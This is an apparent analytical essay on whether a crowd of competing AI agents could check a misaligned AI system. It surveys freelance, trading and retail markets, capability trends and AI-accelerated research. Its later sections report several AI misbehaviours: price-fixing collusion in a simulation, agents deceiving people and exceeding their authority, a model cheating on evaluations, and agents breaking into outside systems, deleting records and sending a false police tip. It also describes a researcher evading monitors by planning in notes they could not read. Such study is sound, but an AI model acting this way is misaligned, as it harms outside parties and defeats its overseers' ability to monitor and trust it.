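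AI agents can increase competition without selling anything themselves, by helping human freelancers. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper in which Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and more than two million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. In the types of work most exposed to AI, demand fell by about 7 per cent after ChatGPT appeared. A freelancer's profile, education, work history and ratings together became about 7.8 per cent less useful for predicting who would get hired. The hourly rate became more useful, and demand moved towards cheaper freelancers.

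The competition argument predicts stronger competition on price, but a shift towards cheaper freelancers doesn't show how much the price of a given job has fallen. The shift could also help a misaligned system at first. If clients care less about reputation, a new seller with no history can win work by charging less than everyone else. Honest agents could do the same, but this would protect against a rich misaligned system only if enough of them did.

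AI has raised demand for some other freelance work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, published with Upwork in November 2026, reports that clients give AI-related projects larger budgets and more hours. Both companies benefit from a favorable account of AI's effect on freelancers. Their finding is still compatible with Siddiq and Zhang's, because a client might pay less for a translation and more for someone to build a translation system.

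Agents are also taking on more valuable work. Anthropic estimated what the work in each Claude Code session would have cost on a freelance website and found the average rose by 27 per cent between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic calls these estimates coarse and uses them mainly for comparisons over time. An increase like this would gradually bring agents into the better-paid parts of the market, where a misaligned system would otherwise have fewer rivals.

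### Financial and cryptocurrency trading

Simple trading programs, or bots, crowded financial markets long before AI agents existed. These bots can't take on unfamiliar tasks, but a misaligned system would have to compete with them to profit from the price differences they trade on.

Experience with these bots partly supports the idea that competition removes profits. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied two investments that follow the same index of American shares, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When the price of one moved first, traders could briefly profit by buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one. The opportunity typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit on each unit traded hardly changed.

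Traders had competed to be faster, and the fastest still took the full profit. Competition among many traders in such a market can leave a slow newcomer with nothing while the best traders remain very profitable. Large AI models are far too slow to win these races directly. A model could write a fast bot, but it would then need money to trade with and computers close to the exchanges, which are hard to get without attracting attention.

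Cryptocurrency markets have a similar pattern. In *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability*, Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025) examined trades that exploit price differences between ordinary cryptocurrency exchanges and exchanges that run automatically on the Ethereum network. They estimate that 19 major traders made about $234 million from 7.2 million such trades between August 2023 and March 2025, or roughly $32 a trade before some costs. Three of the traders made about three quarters of that. Profits also depended on close relationships with the firms that decide the order of transactions on Ethereum.

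In principle anyone can enter this market, and many bots compete in it, but a few traders keep most of the money. Competition from them would probably stop an ordinary AI agent from making a fortune this way. We can be less confident that it would stop an agent that found a better method, because the traders who are ahead have earned large rewards.

AI agents might have a greater advantage in slower trading that depends on understanding news, company reports or rumours, and people are trying them. Anthropic (2026) reported in the March edition of its Economic Index that the share of its developer traffic for automated trading and related work had at least doubled in three months. This includes watching markets and suggesting investments as well as placing orders. According to the June edition, requests for help with computerised trading were among those that rose most at weekends in Claude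 Code, which suggests that many came from people trading in their spare time.

Some of these users give their agents considerable freedom. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, agents that traded cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 out of 10 for independence, one of the highest scores for any kind of work. Anthropic can't tell whether the trades were real or simulated, and it has no record of profits. There may therefore be many separately controlled trading agents, but the study doesn't show how much they earn or whether they reduce what others earn.

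### Prediction markets

Prediction markets let people bet on future events, and their prices are sometimes inconsistent. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a candidate wins costs 55 cents, and one that pays $1 if she loses costs 42 cents. Anyone who buys both spends 97 cents and is certain to receive $1. A bot can find such pairs easily, and each purchase pushes the prices back towards a total of $1.

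*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) estimates that traders made about $40 million from inconsistent prices on Polymarket, a large prediction market. So bots hadn't removed every easy profit. But the total was small compared with the billion dollars in the worked example, and many traders shared it. A misaligned system that captured all of it would be well funded but still far from rich enough to overpower anyone through wealth.

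Other inconsistencies are harder to find. For example, one contract might be about who wins an election and another about how many states the winner carries, and some combinations of their prices make no sense. Finding these inconsistencies requires careful reading, which suits AI agents better than conventional bots. Trading on them could stay profitable after bots have crowded the simpler trades, until many owners use capable agents to do the same. An agent that was unusually good at forecasting could also profit when prices are consistent, though large bets would move prices against it.

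### Online shops

AI agents have so far had a clearer role in online commerce as shoppers and assistants than as independent shopkeepers. Anthropic's Economic Index found that the share of traffic devoted to sales and outreach, such as finding potential customers and drafting emails to them, at least doubled between November 2025 and February 2026. An agent that writes to customers for an established shop lowers the shop's running costs but doesn't add a competitor to the market.

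The *2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 prominent agents, including several that can use a web browser with little human involvement once a task has begun. Such an agent can compare products and fill in an order. It could put pressure on prices by helping buyers find the lowest one, but it doesn't compete with a misaligned AI seller.

*Project Vend* (2025) tested whether an AI could run a small shop in Anthropic's office. For about a month, a version of Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people filled the shelves. The shop started with $1,000 and ended with less than $800. Claude sold metal cubes at a loss and kept charging $3 for a soft drink that employees could take free from a nearby fridge. In a second trial, newer models with better tools mostly made a profit. Neither trial tested competition between shops, and the customers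 were Anthropic employees who enjoyed tricking the AI.

Simulations let researchers repeat such a trial many times. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave AI models $500 and a simulated vending machine to manage over a long period. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But in some runs the same model lost track of deliveries and stopped selling altogether. Later models have done considerably better and more reliably.

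A later version of the simulation put several AI shopkeepers in the same place. Andon Labs, the company behind it, reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded its rivals to agree on prices. The model was instructed to make as much money as it could, and agreeing on prices is a good way to do that in a market with few sellers. A misaligned system among such sellers would share the profits, which is a serious problem for the competition argument. Such an agreement would be much harder to keep among hundreds of sellers, so one small simulation doesn't show that crowded markets would behave the same way.

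Buyers can also weaken competition by choosing badly. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market with 100 AI customers and 300 AI businesses. The customers strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. In such a market, a seller gains little by lowering its price if another has already replied, so the number of sellers would be a poor guide to how low prices would go.

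In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents used real money to buy and sell belongings for 69 employees, each with a budget of $100. They completed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. People with a stronger model got better prices, and those with a weaker one did not seem to notice the disadvantage. Customers normally leave a seller who treats them badly, but they can't if they don't realise it. A more capable misaligned system might therefore keep a bargaining advantage for some time without losing business.

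### When agents keep their rivals going

Markets reduce prices partly by driving out sellers who can't cover their costs. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, created small worlds in which AI agents faced that threat but could also help each other. Each of the 24 worlds had six agents and ran for up to 25 days. An agent began with 38 units of energy, lost 3 a day and a little more each time it called its AI model, and dropped out when it had none left. It could earn energy by solving computer security puzzles, but only three were available each day. Agents could talk, vote and give energy to one another, and Zhang and Shang did not tell them how to treat their rivals.

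In the 12 worlds of the main experiment, agents made 86 transfers of energy. Thirty-four went to agents that could not have covered the next day's charge on their own, and 32 of those were large enough to cover it. Agents were therefore keeping alive their competitors for the same puzzles. If agents in a real market did this, unprofitable sellers would survive longer, and a struggling misaligned system might get help from agents that had no reason to suspect it.

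The agents' help seems to have depended on having something at stake. In four other worlds, Zhang and Shang let agents continue even with no energy. Those agents made 1 transfer, compared with 41 in the comparison worlds, though they still competed for access to the puzzles. In a world with no paid work, agents made no transfers. Cooperation was common but not certain in the 12 main worlds, two of which also had no transfers.

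Most agents also failed to support themselves. Across the main experiment, they earned 944 units of energy, about a quarter of the roughly 3,800 they used. The puzzles were difficult and limited in number, so this is weak evidence of what agents could earn from ordinary customers.

The experiment can't test whether competition lowers prices, because each puzzle paid a fixed 14, 22 or 34 units and nobody could offer to solve one for less. Simulations are most useful for finding unexpected behaviour, such as agreements on prices or gifts to rivals. They are a poor basis for estimating profits, because the designer decides how many customers there are, what they will pay and how easily new sellers can enter. They also leave out much that a real business has to handle, including banks, fraud, taxes and customer lawsuits.

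The table applies the four tests to AI agents alone and leaves out conventional bots.

| Market | Many agents | Comparable ability | Separate control | Selling the same thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Yes | Top agents score closely, but their costs may differ | Many owners, few suppliers | Partly: people still direct much of the work |
| Online freelance projects | Probably in a few categories | No: the best model was far ahead in mid-2026 | Probably, through freelancers who use AI | Rarely without a person |
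| Financial and cryptocurrency trading | Growing, number unknown | Unknown | Probably, including many hobbyists | Unclear: some may only advise or simulate trades |
| Prediction markets | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Bots already trade on simple price differences |
| Online shops | Mostly as buyers and assistants | Large differences in trials | Probably | Rarely as independent shops |

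## Measured AI progress and the time available for a crowd to form

By late 2026, AI agents had crowded few, if any, of the markets where they work. Whether they crowd them before a dangerous misaligned system appears depends on how fast AI improves and whether the steps are small enough for rival sellers to keep up. Epoch AI, a research institute, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, publish the most useful long-running measurements. Both find fast and fairly steady progress overall, but their averages are a much weaker guide to progress in any one skill, including the skills that would make a system dangerous.

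### A steady average

Early models fail nearly all of a new test and later ones pass nearly all of it, so no single test can track AI progress for long. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many tests instead. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the index uses the scores of many models to estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, a method examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. The scale gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150.

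In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then the best score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that progress sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15.

Progress since then has been steady. Thirteen reasoning models set a record on the index between September 2024 and June 2026, and all were within about 2.2 points of Epoch's straight line, which is less than two months of progress at 14 points a year. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 167, within two points of the extrapolated line.

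The first reasoning models came closest to a jump. Twelve weeks after Claude 3.5 Sonnet set the record, OpenAI's o1-mini beat it by 6.6 points, about a year's progress at the old rate. That gain is far too small to count as a jump in AI Impacts' study of past technologies, where even a moderate jump had to equal ten years of progress. But it might have seemed like a jump to a firm that had just spent a year preparing to use the older models.

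### Tasks measured in human hours

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task that an AI agent is expected to complete with a given reliability. Task length is the time a human expert needs. An agent with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

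METR timed skilled people on software and research tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. OpenAI's o3, one of the best models at the time, had a time horizon of around 110 minutes.

The estimated doubling time depends heavily on which years are included. METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with an improved set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days when the fit started in 2024, and 131 days when it started in 2023. Over a year, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the time horizon by about 3.3, while an 89-day one multiplies it by about 17. The 89-day figure reflects more recent progress but comes from fewer models.

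The essay *METR Time Horizons* interprets the new estimates as growth of about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained by trying tasks and getting rewarded for success. Developers could quickly increase the computing power they used for this while it was a small share of their total, but they can't keep doing so once it is a large share.

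METR's best-known series has also reached the limit of what its tasks can measure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of about one hour. In March 2026, METR measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and it warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The time horizon therefore doubled at least four times in about thirteen months, which is an average of at least once every three and a quarter months. Nobody can tell from this series whether progress has sped up or slowed down since.

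All the tasks are in software engineering or research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) points out that AI ability varies greatly between kinds of work. So a doubling every few months is reasonable evidence about agents that sell small software jobs, but rather poor evidence about agents that would manage building projects.

### Sudden gains on single tests

Scores on individual tests have risen much more abruptly than the index. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September under the same conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9 per cent, but the model used software, designed partly by OpenAI, that helps it manage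 what it remembers.

Claude Opus 5 came out five and a half months after Claude Opus 4.6 and scored 6.6 points higher on Epoch's index, which is almost exactly the normal rate of progress. Even at this pace, the ARC-AGI-3 score rose by a factor of 60 between the two models.

The reason lies in how test scores relate to general ability. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each test, so that scores stay near zero while models are too weak for it, rise through the middle and level off near 100 per cent. A simple version of the curve is

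score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (ability − difficulty)))

where a larger *k* makes the middle steeper. The table below applies this to two invented tests with a difficulty of 163. One has a *k* of 0.6 and the other a *k* of 0.1, and ability rises by a steady 7 points every six months.

| Time | Ability | Score on the steep test | Score on the shallow test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 149 | 0.02% | 20% |
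| 6 months | 156 | 1.5% | 33% |
| 12 months | 163 | 50% | 50% |
| 18 months | 170 | 98.5% | 67% |

Someone who watched only the steep test would see no change for six months and then a sudden jump. If that test measured skill at breaking into computers, models could go from harmless to highly capable between one ordinary release and the next, and the index would barely change. In a plain average of 40 tests, going from 0% to 100% on one of them would add only 2.5 percentage points. Epoch's calculation is more complicated than an average, but it dilutes a single result in much the same way.

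An agent's success rate on tasks with many steps can rise just as suddenly. Suppose an attack on a company's network has ten steps and fails if any step fails. An agent that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time completes the attack 11 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per step it succeeds 35 per cent of the time, and at 98 per cent it succeeds 82 per cent of the time. In routine work, where a person can correct a failed step, the agent's owner might not notice these modest improvements in each step.

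Evaluators have looked for such gains in computer security, one of the dangerous skills. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that recent results on its hacking tasks were above the earlier trend. Later evidence is mixed. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the institute placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra among the best models at hacking, while the security company Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. An apparent jump, or the lack of one, may partly reflect the choice of tasks.

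thezvi also singles out a large jump on a test in which the model has to shorten the time needed to train a small language model. He takes it as typical of how quickly AI goes from being little help with a task to being very helpful. That skill is useful to any AI developer, and it could also be useful to a misaligned system that wanted to improve itself.

A rival can be close to the leader in general and still be unable to compete with it at one valuable kind of work, which complicates the competition argument. In the table, a model six months behind the leader scores 33 per cent on the shallow test when the leader scores 50 per cent. On the steep test it scores 1.5 per cent.

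### How far rivals trail the leader

In Epoch's data, 17 models in turn took first place on the index between the end of February 2024 and early June 2026, the last of them Claude Fable 5. The other 16 held first place for a median of 48 days before losing it.

First place passed from one company to another in only nine of the 17 cases, all among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the other eight, OpenAI replaced its own model, sometimes by a margin too small to be meaningful, as when GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points. The nine changes are the better guide to rivalry, because a company that replaces its own model adds no competitor. OpenAI held first place for about 80 per cent of the period, and its longest uninterrupted spell was seven months.

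Still, other companies were close behind the leader. By mid-August 2026, eight developers had a model within 7.4 points of the record, which is about six months of progress. They included Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies. In November, according to thezvi, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were about even on the index.

Open models are the easiest source of independent competitors, because anyone with enough computing power can download and run them without the developer's permission. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, appeared in July 2026, a little over four months after the first model to score higher. The lag was only about a month for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and nearly seven months for GLM-5.2 in June 2026, so four months is typical, but the lag varies.

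Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a slightly longer estimate. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his view that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He may be counting unreleased Anthropic models, which Epoch's public index leaves out.

These short lags support the competition argument. If they persist, a misaligned system built on the best model will seldom be much more capable overall than what other people could buy or download. Its rivals also won't need to pay much for near-equal ability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Fable 5.2, which is available to all users, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, less than the company charged for the previous version.

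But a comparable model becomes a competitor only when someone uses it to sell the same work. Six companies might have nearly equal models while nobody offers an AI bookkeeping service to small builders, and the first system to offer one could still charge what human bookkeepers charge. Epoch's rankings can't show whether such a gap exists or whether the models are good enough to fill it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a trial of six models, among them Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

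A shortage of computing power is less likely to keep rivals out than it used to be. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Many more agents can now run at once, though a handful of owners could be running most of them.

### Working out the timing

AI progress and adoption both have measured rates, so we can compare how long each would take to reach a chosen point. The points used here are a 50 per cent time horizon of one working month (167 hours) for AI progress, and half of American firms using AI for adoption. Both are only illustrative, because a month-long time horizon is not a known danger level, and half of firms could use AI without any market being crowded with AI agents.

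The starting point is early 2025, when the best publicly released models had time horizons of about an hour. Going from 1 hour to 167 hours takes

log₂(167) = 7.4 doublings

Multiplying by the doubling time gives the length of the window.

| Doubling time | Time to a one-month horizon | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 22 months | December 2026 |
| 4 months | 30 months | August 2027 |
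| 7 months | 52 months | Middle of 2029 |

Several estimates made during 2026 are close to a doubling time of four months. Mythos Preview's time horizon of at least 16 hours in March 2026 fits that rate or a slightly faster one. A doubling time of seven months looks too slow for the period since 2025, because it would have produced a time horizon of less than four hours by that month.

The share of firms using AI in any business function rose from 18 to 22 per cent in the eight months to July 2026, according to the Census Bureau. If it keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will reach 50 per cent in early 2031. But new technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first and fastest near the middle. A logistic curve, which has this shape, reaches 50 per cent around the end of 2029 when fitted to the same two figures.

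At all three rates of AI progress, AI reaches the month-long time horizon before half of firms use AI. At the 4-month rate, the gap is more than two years even with the faster adoption curve. But the adoption forecast rests on only two figures, and more recent ones are higher. Kent Applied's figures rose from 17.3 to 24.6 per cent over the eleven months to October 2026. If that rise continues, half of firms will use AI by early 2029 on the S-shaped curve, or by the end of 2029 on the straight line. Adoption would then reach half of firms before AI reaches the month-long horizon only if AI improves at the slowest of the three rates and adoption follows the S-shaped curve.

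Changing the danger threshold changes the window much more than a few months of new survey data does. At the 4-month rate, the window is one year if an agent becomes dangerous once it can do a task that takes a working day (eight hours), and almost four years if it needs a time horizon of a working year (2,000 hours).

#### Adding a jump, or choosing one market

If a breakthrough delivered four doublings at once, the window at the 4-month rate would shrink from 30 months to 14, because those doublings would otherwise have taken 16 months. The next table adds such a jump to each rate.

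| Doubling time | Window without a jump | Window with a jump of four doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 22 months | 10 months |
| 4 months | 30 months | 14 months |
| 7 months | 52 months | 24 months |

Four doublings of the time horizon would be a very large jump by recent standards. If the time horizon doubles every four months while Epoch's index rises by 14 points a year, each doubling corresponds to about 4.7 points on the index, and four correspond to about 19. Since 2024, no new record on the index has beaten the previous one by more than 6.6 points. A jump as large as four doublings is easier to imagine in a single skill than in overall ability, because scores on some tests have risen abruptly.

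A single market can change much faster than the economy as a whole. For example, a market for small software jobs with an adoption lag of one year, also starting in early 2025, would fill after 12 months. That is before AI reaches the month-long time horizon at every rate in the table without a jump, and at two of the three rates with one. On the original adoption curve, it takes about 57 months from the same starting date for half of all firms to use AI, which is longer than all six windows. Judging by the whole economy, one would therefore conclude that the crowd comes too late, even though this market fills in time in five of the six cases.

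Assuming both the jump and the 4-month rate, the crowd would form only about six weeks before the threshold is reached. Most of the agents in it would be older models unless their owners had replaced them immediately.

A one-year lag starting in early 2025 has also proved optimistic for most freelance work. In mid-2026, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index succeeded on only about 16 per cent of projects. In many types of work, agents had not yet reached the point where the adoption lag begins. The example applies best to the narrow set of programming jobs that an agent with a one-hour time horizon could do well and cheaply.

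### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

Every window above depends on the doubling time staying the same. If AI helps researchers build better AI faster, each doubling may take less time than the one before. Suppose the first takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the last. AI then reaches the month-long time horizon in 22 months instead of 30. If each takes 10 per cent longer, perhaps because the remaining problems are harder, AI gets there in 41 months. In the first case, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 40 months. Something would have to stop that in practice, such as a shortage of chips or of time to run experiments, but it explains why forecasts based on compounding gains can become extreme so quickly.

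Whether AI's help grows faster than the problems get harder is largely an economic question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham that METR introduced in July 2026, models this question to examine whether the feedback could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. A company can get a large one-time benefit from AI even if acceleration does not sustain itself.

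In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version, where its central estimate was just under twofold and it wrote that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR read the private version and calculated a 1.97-fold speed-up from one of Anthropic's indicators.

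A factor of two matters because Anthropic uses it as a warning threshold. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, under the company's safety policy, overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI rather than from something else, such as faster growth in computing power. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's mid-July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

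In May 2026, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and loosely worded questions. METR also thought Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is newer and more detailed than Anthropic's August statement, and points to a larger effect. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, until the end of October, with access to internal data and researchers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on its version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast as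 before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI.

The estimate depends on the method and on which models are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the estimate was about 1.7 without the latest of Anthropic's unreleased models, and the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in pace.

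Part of the speed-up may be Anthropic catching up. Its best model scored 144.4 on Epoch's index in early August 2025, almost six points below GPT-5, which came out two days later. By June 2026 Anthropic held the record with 162.5. Its best score had risen 18 points in ten months, while the record had risen only 12.5. thezvi also raises this possibility, and suggests that Anthropic may also have shifted its focus. Epoch's trend line stayed straight through June 2026, which is another reason to doubt a general acceleration. Such an acceleration should have bent the line upwards by then, unless it began very recently or occurred mostly in unreleased models.

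Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several of METR's own doubts, including that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. An engineer may finish one part of a project 12 times as fast and still wait as long as before for an experiment to run.

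Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details would show other companies how to go faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question how well METR can check a company whose cooperation it depends on.

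AI is probably now speeding up Anthropic's research to some degree, but it is much less clear that the speed-up has reached twofold or that it will compound. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. She also says that a naive extrapolation of compounding gains implies superintelligence within a year. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but according to Infobae it had little confidence in that finding because it had changed its mind several times during the assessment.

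An acceleration at one company would weaken the competition argument more than the same acceleration everywhere. If one developer's models improved by 28 points a year on Epoch's index while everyone else's improved by 14, the gap would grow by 7 points in six months and 14 in a year. Seven points is about the distance that separated the first developer from the eighth in August 2026. Rivals that had been comparable would no longer be, even if they kept improving as fast as before. The two leaders showed no sign of such a split in November, when GPT-6.2 Astra was level with Fable 5.2. OpenAI also rates GPT-6.2 Astra as its first released model with a "High" ability to improve AI, so Anthropic is probably not the only company whose models help it develop AI.

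Developers could also choose to slow the process down. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. It also reports that when a newly trained model advances the frontier, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using it for research on later models. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If training one generation takes four months, a 90-day wait would lengthen each cycle of improvement to about seven months. That would give firms more time to adopt agents, if developers kept selling them good ones. But Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. During the pause, honest sellers have to compete using the models they already have.

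## Where dangerous behaviour has first appeared

Developers use a new AI model inside the company before customers can, which AI researchers call internal deployment. The model already writes programs and uses tools during training. Testers then give it difficult tasks, often with some safeguards switched off to see what it can do, and the company's researchers may use it for weeks or months before release. Some research models are never sold. A model that turns out to be misaligned at this stage can act before equally capable agents are on the market, since any that other developers may have built aren't available to customers either.

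Developers also use AI on a scale that outsiders can't match. thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's loose estimate that AI companies run their own models with about 10,000 times as much computing power as members of the public do. According to thezvi in *AI #190*, Anthropic now produces so much code that it has built its own replacement for GitHub to manage it.

A misaligned system deployed internally runs on some of the world's largest collections of AI chips, and its developer pays the bill. On the open market, it would need income to pay for computing power. Because it has no customers inside the developer, it would lose nothing to rivals who charge less.

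### METR's assessment of four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, METR's term for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It covers the four weeks from 16 February. Each company shared unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI, and gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model writes while it reasons). METR then assessed whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment.

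METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. According to the report, they couldn't have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

The agents could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do, which are the skills a rogue deployment needs to last.

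On difficult tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority, mostly to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR documented 44 incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

To test the safeguards, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, but planned the attacks in private notes that the monitors couldn't read. The most advanced models do their hard thinking in written reasoning, which a developer can monitor. METR judged that monitors able to read the researcher's notes would have caught the attacks almost immediately, so current models would find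 such attacks very hard to carry out. This protection would weaken if future models could plan without writing their reasoning down.

METR describes several limits on its own independence. A company could leave the pilot at any point without the public knowing, and could remove or anonymise any unpublished information about itself. METR mentioned such removals only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also depends on good relations with the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor important to the assessment. But METR didn't need the companies' approval to publish, and it stands by its findings.

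METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but no second edition appears to have come out by the end of November. Its October study of Anthropic was about the speed of research, not rogue deployments. The best public assessment of rogue deployments is therefore based on models from February and March, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

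Cheating has since made newer models harder to assess. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model broke the rules more often than any public model METR had evaluated. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the model's 50 per cent time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable, and the range was too wide to tell whether a rival's agent was comparable.

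### The incidents of 2026

From January to September, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into outside organisations' systems without permission. The main public accounts are the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), the Hindustan Times's *‘Significant loss of control’*, and reports from the developers and the UK AI Security Institute. The table lists the best-documented cases by the date they happened, except for three Anthropic break-ins, which it lists by the date they were disclosed.

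| Date | System and setting | Effect on outsiders | Apparent aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hacking test | Read a person's private information | Passing the test |
| May | Google's Gemini, hacking test | Broke into three companies | Passing the test |
| 18 June | OpenAI agent, apparently in research or testing | Entered an Australian Medicare statistics portal | Unclear |
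| 11–13 July | About 700 OpenAI agents, hacking test | Broke into Hugging Face and took some private data | Fooling the test's scorer |
| 18 July | Claude Haiku 4.5, inventing and performing example tasks | Sent police a false tip about a murder | Completing a task |
| 25–28 July | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, UK government hacking test | Targeted real people and organisations, with no known harm | Passing the test |
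| Disclosed 30 July | Three Anthropic models, hacking tests | Broke into three organisations | Passing the test |
| 20 September | OpenAI research model, training | Contacted an outside chatbot | Unclear |

All of these cases belong at the lowest danger level, unauthorised harmful action, though a few barely reach it. For example, police never received the false tip because the website marked it as spam. There is no evidence in any of these cases that an agent tried to earn or steal money.

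The harm was real but limited. In one of Anthropic's three break-ins, a model mistook a real business for its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Another model uploaded a malicious program that real computers installed, and a third got into unrelated accounts before backing off, according to Hindustan Times. The Medicare portal held only totals for health spending and drug subsidies, and the Australian government said the agent had seen no personal information.

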